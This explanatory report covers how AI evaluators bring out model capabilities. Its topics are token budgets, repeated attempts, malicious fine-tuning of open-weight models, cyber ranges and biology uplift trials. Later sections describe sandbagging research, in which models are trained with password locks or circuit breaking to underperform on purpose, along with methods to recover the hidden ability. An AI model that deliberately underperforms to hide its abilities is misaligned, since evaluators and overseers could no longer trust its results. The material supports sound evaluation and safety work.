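If a model's score is still rising when the token budget runs out, the result is only a lower bound on what the model can do. McFadyen and colleagues treated a score as level if, over the last doubling of the budget, it rose at a rate of less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens. By this standard, all six models had levelled off on HealthBench within the usual 16,000 tokens. All six were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten were still improving on the capture-the-flag puzzles at 50 million. Results on the other public tests were mixed. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while most of the later ones kept improving.

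A flat curve can have different causes. Two of the five models levelled off on The Last Ones. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had probably reached the limit of its ability, whereas the newest, Mythos Preview, had already completed most of the steps and had little left to gain.

Extra compute seems to help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an exploit. In HealthBench, the model has no tools and nothing to check an answer against. Many tests of biological knowledge share that format, so a small compute budget may understate a model's ability much less in biology than in cybersecurity. This is only a guess, because the study included no test of weapons-related biology. McFadyen and colleagues caution that HealthBench scores might rise with a different scaffold or a better grader.

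### Answering again and starting again

The study distinguishes between a model submitting another answer within the same run, using everything it has learned so far, and starting over in a new run.

Submitting again raised success rates on all five tests. Compared with the first answer alone, the gains were 6 points on FrontierMath, 10 on TerminalBench, 14 on both SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points when the model learned whether each answer was right and 9 when it didn't. Such feedback is realistic for an attacker who can see whether an exploit works, but not for someone asking an open question in biology.

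Even the runs without feedback were scored generously, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was right. A user would more likely take the first or last answer. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most tests, especially HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

Splitting a fixed budget into ten fresh runs of equal length, instead of using it all on one long run, raised the success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but by only about three points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, and six on TerminalBench. On long tasks, ten short attempts may all stop too soon to succeed. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

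Fresh starts raised scores most on HealthBench, from 50% to 78%, but part of that gain may be measurement error. The grader was a small language model whose scores were often off by more than 0.2 on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out because they go in both directions about equally often. But pass@10 requires only one of ten attempts to score above the threshold, so a model has ten chances to pass because of a grade that is too high. This objection doesn't apply to Humanity's Last Exam, where a check against two stronger graders found one wrongly accepted answer among 2,186 incorrect ones.

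### Newer models gain more

Newer models generally scored higher at large budgets, and on the cyber puzzles, FrontierMath and TerminalBench their scores also rose faster as the budget grew. To find out why, McFadyen and colleagues examined individual tasks, counting a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two separate runs. From the oldest model to the newest, the estimated chance that a task of average difficulty was within reach rose by 49 percentage points on the cyber puzzles and 63 on FrontierMath, compared with 4 on SWE-Bench Pro. Newer models also solved the tasks within their reach more reliably on every test except HealthBench.

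Token savings were less consistent. On the 27 cyber puzzles that every model could solve, the fitted trend shows the newest model using about 40% as many output tokens as the oldest, but there was no clear change on Humanity's Last Exam. AISI's July summary also reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test.

A test with a small budget therefore tends to understate a new model's capabilities more than an old one's. If a developer keeps the same budget every year to make results comparable, its reports may show slower progress than the models are making.

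### The effect on cyber results

Among dangerous capabilities, the effect is best documented for cybersecurity. In the March 2026 experiments, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Evaluators who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models. No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens.

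Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of points. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, which works out to between five and six points per doubling. Such a difference could determine whether a model crosses a capability threshold. A run at AISI's limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, which many criminals could afford. Deciding when to stop raising the budget is harder, because the next ten points may cost several times as much as the last ten.

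The token budget also affects a model's estimated time horizon. This is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled human would take. AISI uses a rate of 80%. When the budget rose from 2.5 to 50 million tokens, the estimated horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours for one recent model, and from about 2 hours to 14 for the strongest models.

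This is probably because longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. For each of 211 software tasks and 78 cyber puzzles, AISI compared the successful run that used the fewest tokens with the time a skilled person would take. The tokens needed grew as a power of that time, with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task 60 times as long needs about 18 to 60 times as many tokens. AISI also gives a rule of thumb of thousands of tokens for a minute's work, millions for an hour's and billions for a week's. These figures imply a steeper rise than the exponent does, so they are best read as very rough. Individual tasks also vary considerably around the trend.

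Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons why the cost of running models rises. Models take on work that would also cost more if a person did it, and they may use more computing relative to the human cost of the same work. Only the second makes a model less economical compared with human labour. An attacker who uses 50 million tokens on a job that would take an expert two days may still pay less than the expert would cost.

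Estimates of the speed of progress change too. For models released over the year before the July 2026 study, the trend in cyber time horizons was about 60% steeper with a limit of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* gives the doubling time as 40 to 50 days at the higher limit and 67 to 91 days at the lower. Part of the measured rate of progress therefore depends on the test's token budget. The trend was rapid at either limit, but a government estimating how long it has to prepare would get noticeably different answers.

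### Three published numbers that changed

Three cases from 2024 and 2025 show how elicitation affected results that were already published. AI Lab Watch collected them to argue that developers were underestimating their models. It chose them as examples of bad elicitation, so they show how large the underestimate can be rather than its typical size.

| Test | First figure | Other figure | Known difference |
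|---|---|---|---|
| AI research tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded version) | 0.21 (Anthropic) | 0.51 (METR) | Different evaluators; details unclear |
| One set of cyber tests | 5% (Meta) | 100% (other researchers) | Better elicitation |
| Google DeepMind's AI research test | about 0.15 | about 0.72 | One attempt, then several |

The first case involves RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that METR developed. METR had tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also called Sonnet 3.6, and obtained a score of 0.51 on a subset of the tasks. Anthropic got 0.21 for the same model on the same subset. Anthropic was then assessing the model's successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 0.24 (*Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*). The improvement between models was therefore 0.03, a tenth of the difference between the two evaluators' scores for the older model.

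Anthropic said that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. AI Lab Watch assumes that Anthropic's elicitation was worse, though perhaps for a good reason, and complains that the company did not explain. Weaker elicitation is a reasonable guess, but the two groups may also have used different time limits or combined repeated runs differently. For example, if METR reported the best of several runs and Anthropic reported the average, both scores could be correct but measure different things. The case does show that Anthropic's score was not an upper limit on the model's ability.

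Meta took its own tests as ruling out dangerous cyber abilities. Other researchers repeated them with better elicitation, and on one set of tests the success rate rose from 5% to 100%. The GPT-4 Turbo result on memory errors also started at 5%, so the two results probably come from the same experiment. If they do, the new scaffold accounts for the rise to 71%, and repeated attempts could account for the rest. With a 71% chance on each independent attempt, a model would succeed at least once in five attempts 99.8% of the time. AI Lab Watch does not think the model had dangerous cyber abilities, so Meta's conclusion may have been right even though its evidence did not support it.

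Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, giving its model one attempt at each task. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. The increase did not come from a better model, prompts or tools. If the score were a simple success rate and the attempts were independent, eight attempts would be enough to raise 15% to about 73%. The lower score matters to a researcher who wants to hand over a task and walk away, while a laboratory that can run many attempts and keep the best would get something closer to the higher one.

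Of the three cases, only DeepMind's isolates a single cause. Several things may have changed at once in the other two, so they don't show which elicitation method matters most.

### Comparing models tested under different conditions

When Anthropic tested an older and a newer Claude model on RE-Bench with the same set-up, the newer one did slightly better. But a reader who compared METR's score for the older model (0.51) with Anthropic's score for the newer one (0.24) would conclude that the newer model was much worse at AI research. Before comparing scores from different sources, a reader needs to know at least the token budget, the tools and scaffold, the number of attempts, and whether the model got any feedback.

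Published reports often leave out the limits set on a model and the number of runs it made. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 sources for the tests in their study, including developers' system cards, the papers that introduced the tests and public leaderboards. Of these, 69% did not report a token budget, 77% did not report a time limit, and 56% did not report the number of separate runs per task. Some sources had no token budget to report because time or steps were limited instead, but many gave no limit of any kind.

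A comparison under equal conditions is fair but may still be uninformative. At a small budget, two models may look alike because both fail the hardest tasks, even though one would solve them with a larger budget. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing models over a wide range of budgets, with the same limits for each. If one model stays clearly ahead throughout, the ranking is fairly reliable. If the lead changes as the budget grows, the better model depends on the user's budget.

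Equal conditions can also favour one model even when the scaffold wasn't tuned for the older one. For example, a budget that is ample for a model that works briefly may constrain one that explores more. Evaluators can instead give each model the best set-up they can find for it, which is closer to what a determined attacker would do. But they then have to spend comparable effort on each model, or the result will partly reflect how much effort each one received.

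The same problem affects academic research on what AI can do. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education, science and other applied fields. It compared the best model in each paper with the strongest one publicly available when the tests were run. It scored both on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests and sets GPT-5 at 150. In the median paper, the best model was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. This lag was growing by about four points a year.

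The size of that gap is uncertain, because only 18% of the papers with readable full text said when the tests took place. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication. If the true delay were a year, the median gap would be 3.8 points. It was 3.5 points among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the scale. All the estimates have the same sign, but the highest is about three times the lowest. Some papers may also have been wrongly classed as using very old models. The audit classed 995 papers from 2025 and early 2026 as relying on GPT-3.5 or an older model, but only 207 of them named GPT-3.5 or GPT-3. Most of the others said "ChatGPT" without a version.

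Weak elicitation is harder to detect than an old model because papers seldom describe the set-up. Many current models can reason at length before they answer, and users can often switch this on or off. Among papers that tested such models, 21% of full texts and only 2% of abstracts reported the setting used. Among papers on models that can use tools, fewer than 6% reported whether the model had any available during the test. Yet about half of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" or language models in general. A doctor who reads that AI fails at diagnosis may not learn that the study tested a small model from two years earlier, without tools or extended reasoning.

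Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how such choices could add up on a software test. They start from a published score of 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, apply nine downgrades in turn, such as an older model, a weaker scaffold and no tools, and end at 9.9%. They measured only three of the nine steps on the test itself and estimated the rest. All three measured steps also involve a change of model, so the effect of elicitation alone could be much smaller.

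The audit doesn't show that the papers' conclusions were wrong, since nobody repeated the tests with better models. It found no clear sign that papers with negative conclusions used weaker models than papers with positive ones. The estimated difference was 0.3 points in the opposite direction and consistent with zero. The papers concern ordinary professional tasks, not weapons or cyberattacks. Developers who run dangerous-capability tests usually have access to their newest model, so they avoid the problem of testing outdated ones. But they still risk underestimating what that model can do whenever they test it with too few tokens, too few attempts or the wrong tools.

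## How much elicitation is enough

There is nearly always another prompt, tool or round of training that would raise a model's score a little further. Evaluators therefore have to stop somewhere before claiming that a model lacks an ability, and readers can't judge the claim without knowing where. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that elicitation has "no clear boundary" and calls the right amount an open question.

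### Matching the attacker's effort

DeepMind defines the goal of elicitation as the score a model would reach with about as much extra training, prompting and computing as a motivated attacker would use. This makes sense for misuse, because an ability that no attacker can bring out does no harm. But it requires evaluators to know a lot about attackers. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists three ways attackers differ: their skill at elicitation, their computing power, and their knowledge of the subject, which they need to write good prompts and judge the answers. A criminal group might build an excellent scaffold and still be unable to tell a sound virology protocol from a bad one. Evaluators therefore need a separate estimate for each kind of attacker.

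Developers may adopt this standard without giving the figures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' safety policies, discusses one in which the developer promises to scale elicitation to the attackers' resources and lists techniques such as fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). The reviewers gave the policy 75% on this point. They wanted to know what resources the developer assumed attackers would have and how much computing it used for fine-tuning. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether a developer has met the standard.

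The number of attackers matters too. If 300 people each have an independent 1% chance of finding a much better technique, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them will, and that person may publish it. A developer that matches the typical attacker could therefore still miss that technique. DeepMind considers putting in more quality-adjusted effort than any likely attacker, but thinks this is probably too conservative and a poor use of resources. That view is reasonable for a model far below a capability threshold, where extra work would not change any decision, but harder to defend for a model just below one.

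The standard also doesn't fit a model that pursues its own aims. Such a model doesn't need anyone to elicit its abilities, so we can't judge what it might do from an attacker's budget.

### Stopping when the score levels off

Evaluators who know little about attackers can keep raising the budget until the score stops rising. If they state how small a gain they count as no longer rising, as McFadyen and colleagues did, readers can use a published curve of scores by budget to check that the score has levelled off. But evaluators may never reach that point. On AISI's capture-the-flag puzzles, scores were still rising at the largest budget.

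A score that stays flat as the token budget grows shows only that more tokens don't help with the current tools, scaffold and prompts. Suppose a model without a debugger solves 40% of a set of exploit tasks at both 10 million and 50 million tokens. With a debugger, it might solve 60% at 10 million. Evaluators would have to vary the tools, scaffold and prompts before treating 40% as the model's limit. Testing every combination soon becomes expensive, since even five prompts, four scaffolds and three budgets make 60 combinations.

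Evaluators could also stop at the budget per run that makes each success cheapest. AISI and Irregular calculated this cost by dividing the money spent on hard cyber challenges by the number of successes. Successes are so rare on a small budget that each one is expensive, but on a very large budget, much of the money prolongs runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake. For instance, if a $10 run succeeds 5% of the time, a $30 run 30% and a $60 run 40%, each success costs $200, $100 and $150 respectively, so the evaluator would stop at $30.

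An attacker may care about something other than minimising cost per success. Someone who expects the target to notice a failed attempt would pay $60 for a better chance of success. The method also can't be used when a model has never succeeded, because there is no cost per success to minimise, and that is when evaluators want to claim that a dangerous capability is ruled out.

Too much tuning, on the other hand, can inflate the score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a group of governments for outside evaluators, warns of overfitting, or tailoring the set-up to the particular test. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 50 tasks, and evaluators try 20 equally good prompts. The best prompt will score about 63% on average, by luck alone. Evaluators can avoid this by choosing the prompt on one set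 of tasks and reporting its score on another. The Network also asks them to record each change they made, why they made it and how it affected the score. For a rule-out claim, this error is on the safe side, because failing even with an inflated score is stronger evidence that the model lacks the capability.

### Leaving a margin

A developer can stop elicitation sooner if it leaves room for later improvements. It tests whether the model has come within a certain distance of the capability threshold, rather than whether the model has reached it. DeepMind describes developers measuring this distance in months or in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. They then choose a test result that would indicate that a model is that far from the threshold. When a model reaches this result, they should still have time to prepare safeguards.

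The margin has to cover better elicitation of the current model as well as the progress of the next one. AISI's protocol cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance by as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would have. If training compute doubles between tests and better elicitation is worth another factor of five, the developer needs a tenfold margin, assuming the two effects multiply. A fourfold margin would not cover even the low end of the range AISI cites for elicitation alone.

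Elicitation gains are also uneven. The jump from 5% to 100% on one of Meta's cyber tests would have exceeded almost any margin. A margin may substitute well for the last refinements to a prompt, but it can't safely replace tools, enough computing power or room for the model to reason. Evaluators could estimate a suitable margin by measuring how much their best elicitation improved on a simple prompt with earlier models. They also need tests that show partial progress. DeepMind prefers tasks with milestones because a pass-or-fail result doesn't show how close a failed model came to passing.

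### Worst-case training and released weights

Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this method malicious fine-tuning. The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could train the released model further but could not build one like it from scratch.

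OpenAI researchers started by rewarding gpt-oss for complying with dangerous requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist data. Early tests had shown that it was weakest at finding errors in laboratory protocols, so they had OpenAI's o3 insert mistakes into published protocols for gpt-oss to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges and kept the professional-level ones for the final test.

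Testing only the released model could have been misleading. On one biology test, it scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model beat the human experts. On debugging protocols, the retrained model still scored below the experts, and taking the most common of several answers did not help. On OpenAI's own biology tests, it beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High threshold, so Wallace and colleagues took the results as support for releasing gpt-oss. That inference depends on OpenAI having elicited o3 well enough.

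Elicitation has to meet a stricter standard if a model's weights will be released, because the developer can't take them back. If someone finds a better way to elicit dangerous abilities from a model on the developer's servers, the developer can tighten its filters, close accounts or withdraw the model. Once people have downloaded the weights, they can remove refusals, train the model on whatever they like and run it unmonitored. Before release, evaluators therefore have to anticipate what people may do for as long as the model remains useful, whereas their findings about a closed model mainly have to hold until the next test. A developer that keeps its weights private also needs the stricter standard if it can't be confident of preventing their theft.

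OpenAI also asked how much gpt-oss would add to the dangers of models already available for download. In outside tests by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the retrained model scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. Wallace and colleagues had not given the competing models the same malicious training, so the gap probably overstates what gpt-oss added. If developers used this comparison to decide on releases, though, each could accept a small increase over the best open model, and the increases could add up to a large one without any single release looking serious.

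Someone has to decide how far even worst-case training should go. A state could spend more than the imagined attacker, and techniques will improve. Wallace and colleagues had an advantage over most attackers in 2025 because they used OpenAI's best internal training methods, but such methods tend to spread. The team also left out AI self-improvement because they considered the model far from the threshold and did not expect more training to change that.

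### Abilities hidden on purpose

All these standards assume that the elicitation methods work. Researchers can test that assumption by hiding an ability in a model and then trying to recover it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform well when a password appeared in the prompt and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to restore the good performance without the password. Because they knew how well each model did with the password, they could measure how much of the ability they had recovered.

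The experiments used models of about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and covered programming, mathematics, finding faults in code, and multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden ability when the model had to write a long answer. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, probably because each answer contains so little information. Training on one subject also unlocked ability in others, in some cases even when each subject had its own password.

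Training on poor examples worked less well. Models trained on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, did better than Llama 7B but often stayed well below the level they reached when given the password, however many examples they saw. Evaluators face the same problem when a model may be better than any human or model that could demonstrate the task. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by training it on examples from an earlier Claude, and that their own results weaken the conclusions from such tests.

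When evaluators lack good examples, they can have the model attempt the problems and reward its correct answers. In one version, Greenblatt and colleagues sampled 640 answers per round and trained the model on the best 64, for 50 rounds. This recovered most of the ability in programming and fault-finding. The method worked badly in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating one so weak that it rarely produced a correct answer to reward.

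Real abilities may stay hidden for more complicated reasons than a password. Greenblatt and colleagues had also added the password lock to models that were already trained. When they built very small models with the lock in place from the start, eliciting the ability took two to four times as many examples. They could tell when elicitation had fallen short because they knew that the ability was there, an advantage that evaluators of a new model don't have.

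Later work shows that fine-tuning can fail where simpler methods succeed. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) tested several methods on small Mistral models. Two had password locks, and two had a lock based on circuit breaking, a technique that disrupts the internal activity behind an ability. The table gives each method's accuracy in per cent.

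| Method | Password, base model | Password, instruction-tuned | Circuit-broken, base model | Circuit-broken, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the answer for the model | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
| Five examples in the prompt | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on | 39 | 21 | 55 | 34 |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |
| Altering selected attention heads | 52 | 52 | 57 | 39 |

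Altering attention heads, the components that move information between different parts of a text, was the most consistent method but not the best on every model. An evaluator who only fine-tuned the password-locked, instruction-tuned model would have recorded about 20%, while including five examples in the prompt gave 51%. The fine-tuning results on the password-locked models also varied considerably between repeated trials. Trying different kinds of methods and using the highest confirmed score is therefore safer than relying on whichever method worked best in earlier research.

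*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) had more success with a method that intervenes on a model's internal activity. The method did as well as fine-tuning on eleven password-locked models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On locked models released by other researchers, it recovered 94% and 99% of the hidden ability in two Mistral models but only 44% in Gemma-2-9B. The paper also extended the method to writing code, a task on which *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) had found that only fine-tuning worked. All these models are far smaller than the frontier models of 2026, so the recovery rates may not apply to those. The results also don't show whether a frontier model might underperform on purpose.

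### What outside evaluators can try

Outside evaluators can use these methods only if the developer lets them. Fine-tuning requires permission to train the model, and altering attention heads requires access to its internals. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access and matches them to standards in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

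| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What they learn about the developer's own tests | Time | Standard in the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Question it, including versions without refusal training; read its reasoning; switch filters off | General statements about results and methods | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| AL2 | Also fine-tune it, change how it selects words and see the probabilities it assigns to them | Detailed methods | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
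| AL3 | Also inspect and change its internal activity and train it towards goals of their own design | Full reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

At AL1, evaluators can write prompts, build scaffolds and repeat attempts, but they can't do the fine-tuning that unlocked most of Greenblatt's models. AL2 allows fine-tuning and saves time by letting evaluators read the probability of an answer directly instead of estimating it from many samples. Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer AL2 now, using technical controls and confidentiality agreements to protect their secrets. They consider AL3 more experimental, since at the time of writing outside evaluators had not tried such deep access on a closed model. AL3 would also make it easier to steal the model or reconstruct its design.

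Time is often the tighter limit. AISI and Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find obvious problems but can't design new tests, build a scaffold for the model or rerun tests that went wrong. Deeper access only partly makes up for a short testing period, because evaluators need time to use it. But if testing takes longer, the developer may keep changing the model and release a different version from the one tested.

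Money limits elicitation too. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one public leaderboard cost about $40,000 for 21,730 runs, covering nine models and nine tests. That is less than $2 per run, but one pass through a single test can cost $2,829 with a frontier model. Another project found that the cost of identical tasks varied by a factor of 33 across set-ups, mainly because of the scaffold. An evaluator with a small budget may thus be able to afford to test one scaffold, but not to compare it with others to see whether it was a good one.

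If outside evaluators find nothing in a week, that is weak evidence about what people could do with the model over the following year, because attackers have no deadline once the model is public.

### When to stop repeating a test

Evaluators also need to decide how many times to repeat each task. They usually fix the number in advance, so they may waste runs on tasks whose results are already clear and have too few left for the uncertain ones. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents optstop, a free AISI tool that determines during the test whether more runs are worthwhile.

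After each batch of results, optstop calculates a credible interval, the range that contains the model's true success rate with a stated probability, here 97%. It stops sampling when the interval is narrower than a target chosen by the evaluator, such as five percentage points. It can also stop when further runs barely narrow the interval. The tool applies these rules both to repeated runs of one task and to a whole group of tasks, so it can stop running a task that meets a stopping rule while continuing with the others. It doesn't shorten individual runs or reduce their token budgets.

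Rare successes require more caution, because a single one may reveal a dangerous ability. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target, so a five-point target becomes, in effect, a one-point target. In a simple model with independent runs and no prior preference for any success rate, 68 failures in a row would meet the five-point target and 348 would meet the one-point target. Optstop's numbers will differ because it uses a more complex model that combines results across tasks.

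Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, covering three kinds of scoring, each at low, medium and high performance. In each setting, he ran about 2,000 trials and checked when optstop would have stopped. Stopping there would have cut the number of trials by 57% to 97%. Scores from the shortened tests differed from the full-test scores by 0.6 percentage points on average and 2.2 at most. Three of the settings did not have enough data on their own to establish that the two scores were equivalent, but the pooled results supported equivalence.

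These settings used public question sets and writing tasks. None had a success rate low enough to trigger the extra caution, which Pilditch tested separately. AISI's *Optimal stopping*, a summary for evaluators, says that savings are smaller when fewer runs are planned. Ten attempts at an attack like The Last Ones would leave the interval far too wide for the precision rule to apply. The intervals can also contain the true rate less often than they should. In one simulation of pass-or-fail tasks, they did so about 80% of the time instead of the intended 94%.

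An estimate can be precise even when elicitation is incomplete. If a model fails 348 times with a scaffold that keeps losing its notes, optstop would correctly end the test, but the same model might succeed 40% of the time with a better scaffold.

The tool can still help with elicitation if evaluators use the runs it saves to test other scaffolds, larger token budgets or a fine-tuned version of the model. If they stopped after 348 of 2,000 planned runs, they would have 1,652 left for these tests.

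## From a test score to real-world harm

Even the best elicitation shows only how well a model does on a test. Evaluators can draw conclusions about harm only if the test also has construct validity, meaning that it measures the ability its designers say it measures, and external validity, meaning that its results hold in real conditions. A multiple-choice exam on laboratory methods has poor construct validity if candidates can pass by noticing which answers sound like an examiner's. Even if the exam does measure knowledge of the methods, it may have poor external validity, because someone who knows the methods may still contaminate the samples when carrying them out.

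### Questions and laboratory work in biology

Götting and colleagues (2025) built the Virology Capabilities Test from 322 questions about problems in virology laboratories, such as why an experiment failed. Virologists with internet access correctly answered an average of 22.1% of the questions they received in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, then one of the strongest models, scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts on the questions each expert had answered.

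The test comes closer to practical skill than most question sets, because it asks about details that laboratory workers learn by experience and rarely write down. But a model that scores twice as high as virologists is not twice as good at virology, because an expert at the bench can look at the cells again, run a control and see whether a fix works, none of which a written question allows. The experts may also have scored low partly because some questions have more than one defensible answer.

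Hong and colleagues (February 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either models from mid-2025 or the internet alone for hands-on laboratory tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic material. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%).

A difference of one person is weak evidence either way. By the usual approximation, the result is consistent with anything from the models cutting the completion rate by nearly four fifths to almost tripling it. A trial of this size would have had an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if the models had raised the completion rate from 6.6% to more than 20%.

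The individual tasks are more informative, because more people completed them. The group with models did better on four of the five. The largest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. In a post-hoc analysis, meaning one devised after seeing the data, people with models were an estimated 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have made people about a quarter less likely to succeed or more than two and a half times as likely.

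That range matters more when an attack has several stages. Suppose an attack requires three tasks in a row, success on each is fairly rare, and a model multiplies the chance of success on each task by the same factor. A factor of 1.4 per task would multiply the chance of completing all three by about 2.7. The two ends of the interval would give overall factors of 0.4 and 18.

Hong and colleagues' trial therefore neither confirms nor rules out danger, and adding more participants would only partly solve the problem. The participants were novices, who may fail because they lack manual skill even when the model's advice is good. Someone with a year of laboratory training might gain more from a model that is good at troubleshooting, and a serious attacker would have longer to practise. But a person who completed every task in the trial would still be far from having a weapon.

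The models in the trial are also out of date, and nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with models from 2026. The other evidence on uplift in biology, such as the study of novices writing protocols and Anthropic's expert probing of Mythos 5.2, covers only written plans. Repeating the trial with current models and similar volunteers would show whether the effect has grown, even if novices are the wrong people to study. Adding a group with some laboratory training would test the more worrying case.

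### Simulated networks without defenders

AISI's simulated networks have good construct validity because they directly test the ability they are meant to measure. A model that finishes The Last Ones or Cooling Tower, as Claude Mythos Preview did in 2026, has carried out a complete attack.

The networks have no active defenders. In a real company, monitoring software may flag a login at an odd hour, and staff can then disconnect the machine, reset passwords or call in specialists. No one intervenes when a model attacks The Last Ones, even if its activity would be easy to detect.

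To see how much this could matter, suppose defenders have the same independent chance of stopping the attack at each of the 32 steps of The Last Ones. Suppose also that the model would succeed 60% of the time without defenders, as the later version of Mythos Preview did.

| Chance of being stopped at each step | Chance of getting through all 32 steps unstopped | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|
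| 0% | 100% | 60% |
| 2% | 52% | 31% |
| 5% | 19% | 12% |
| 10% | 3% | 2% |

These chances are assumptions, not AISI's measurements. In a real attack, they would not be independent, since a company that misses the first ten steps will probably miss the next ten. Evaluators also can't learn how easily defenders would notice a model by watching it on an undefended network. Being noisy has no consequences there, so a noisy attack doesn't show that the model couldn't carry out a quiet one.

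Ten attempts on one real company are also less likely to succeed than ten attempts on a simulation that resets each time, because the company's defenders may fix the vulnerability after a failed attack. But attackers can move on to other companies. If an attacker has a 2% chance of getting into each of 100 similar companies, and the results are independent, the chance of getting into at least one is 87%.

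The simulation could also make attacks look harder than they are. On a real network, one reused password might let an attacker skip half the steps, and a person could help the model when it gets stuck. OpenAI's models broke into a real company's systems, Hugging Face's, in July 2026, though one case is little evidence of how often models would succeed. In OpenAI's browser tests, by contrast, no model succeeded against a fully protected target. These results support concern about weakly defended networks, but they don't show how models would do against an organisation that watches its network closely. AISI could narrow that uncertainty by running the same attacks with standard monitoring switched on and recording how far the model gets before the first alert.

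### How METR computes a time horizon

In software and AI research, the most widely cited measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Ziegler, Barnes, Chan et al., 2025), which introduced the measure, put the 50% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models at the time, at around 50 minutes and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

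METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR starts with tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score. It pays skilled professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so that one hour and four hours give two hours. Where it lacks reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from quality checks. METR then chooses a scaffold using a small set of practice tasks and runs the model six times on each task in a larger set. Reviewers check the results for cheating and for runs that ended because the token budget was too small.

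Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts success from the length of the task. If *t* is the time a human needs, the curve can be written as:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, since the formula gives one half when *t* equals *h*, and *β* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives the horizon at any other success rate. For instance, if a model has a 50% horizon of ten hours and an 80% horizon of two hours, its 99% horizon on the curve is about three minutes.

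METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it can't measure them well. In a note from January 2026, METR estimates that it would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, no model could score above 98%, and every model would have a 99% horizon of zero.

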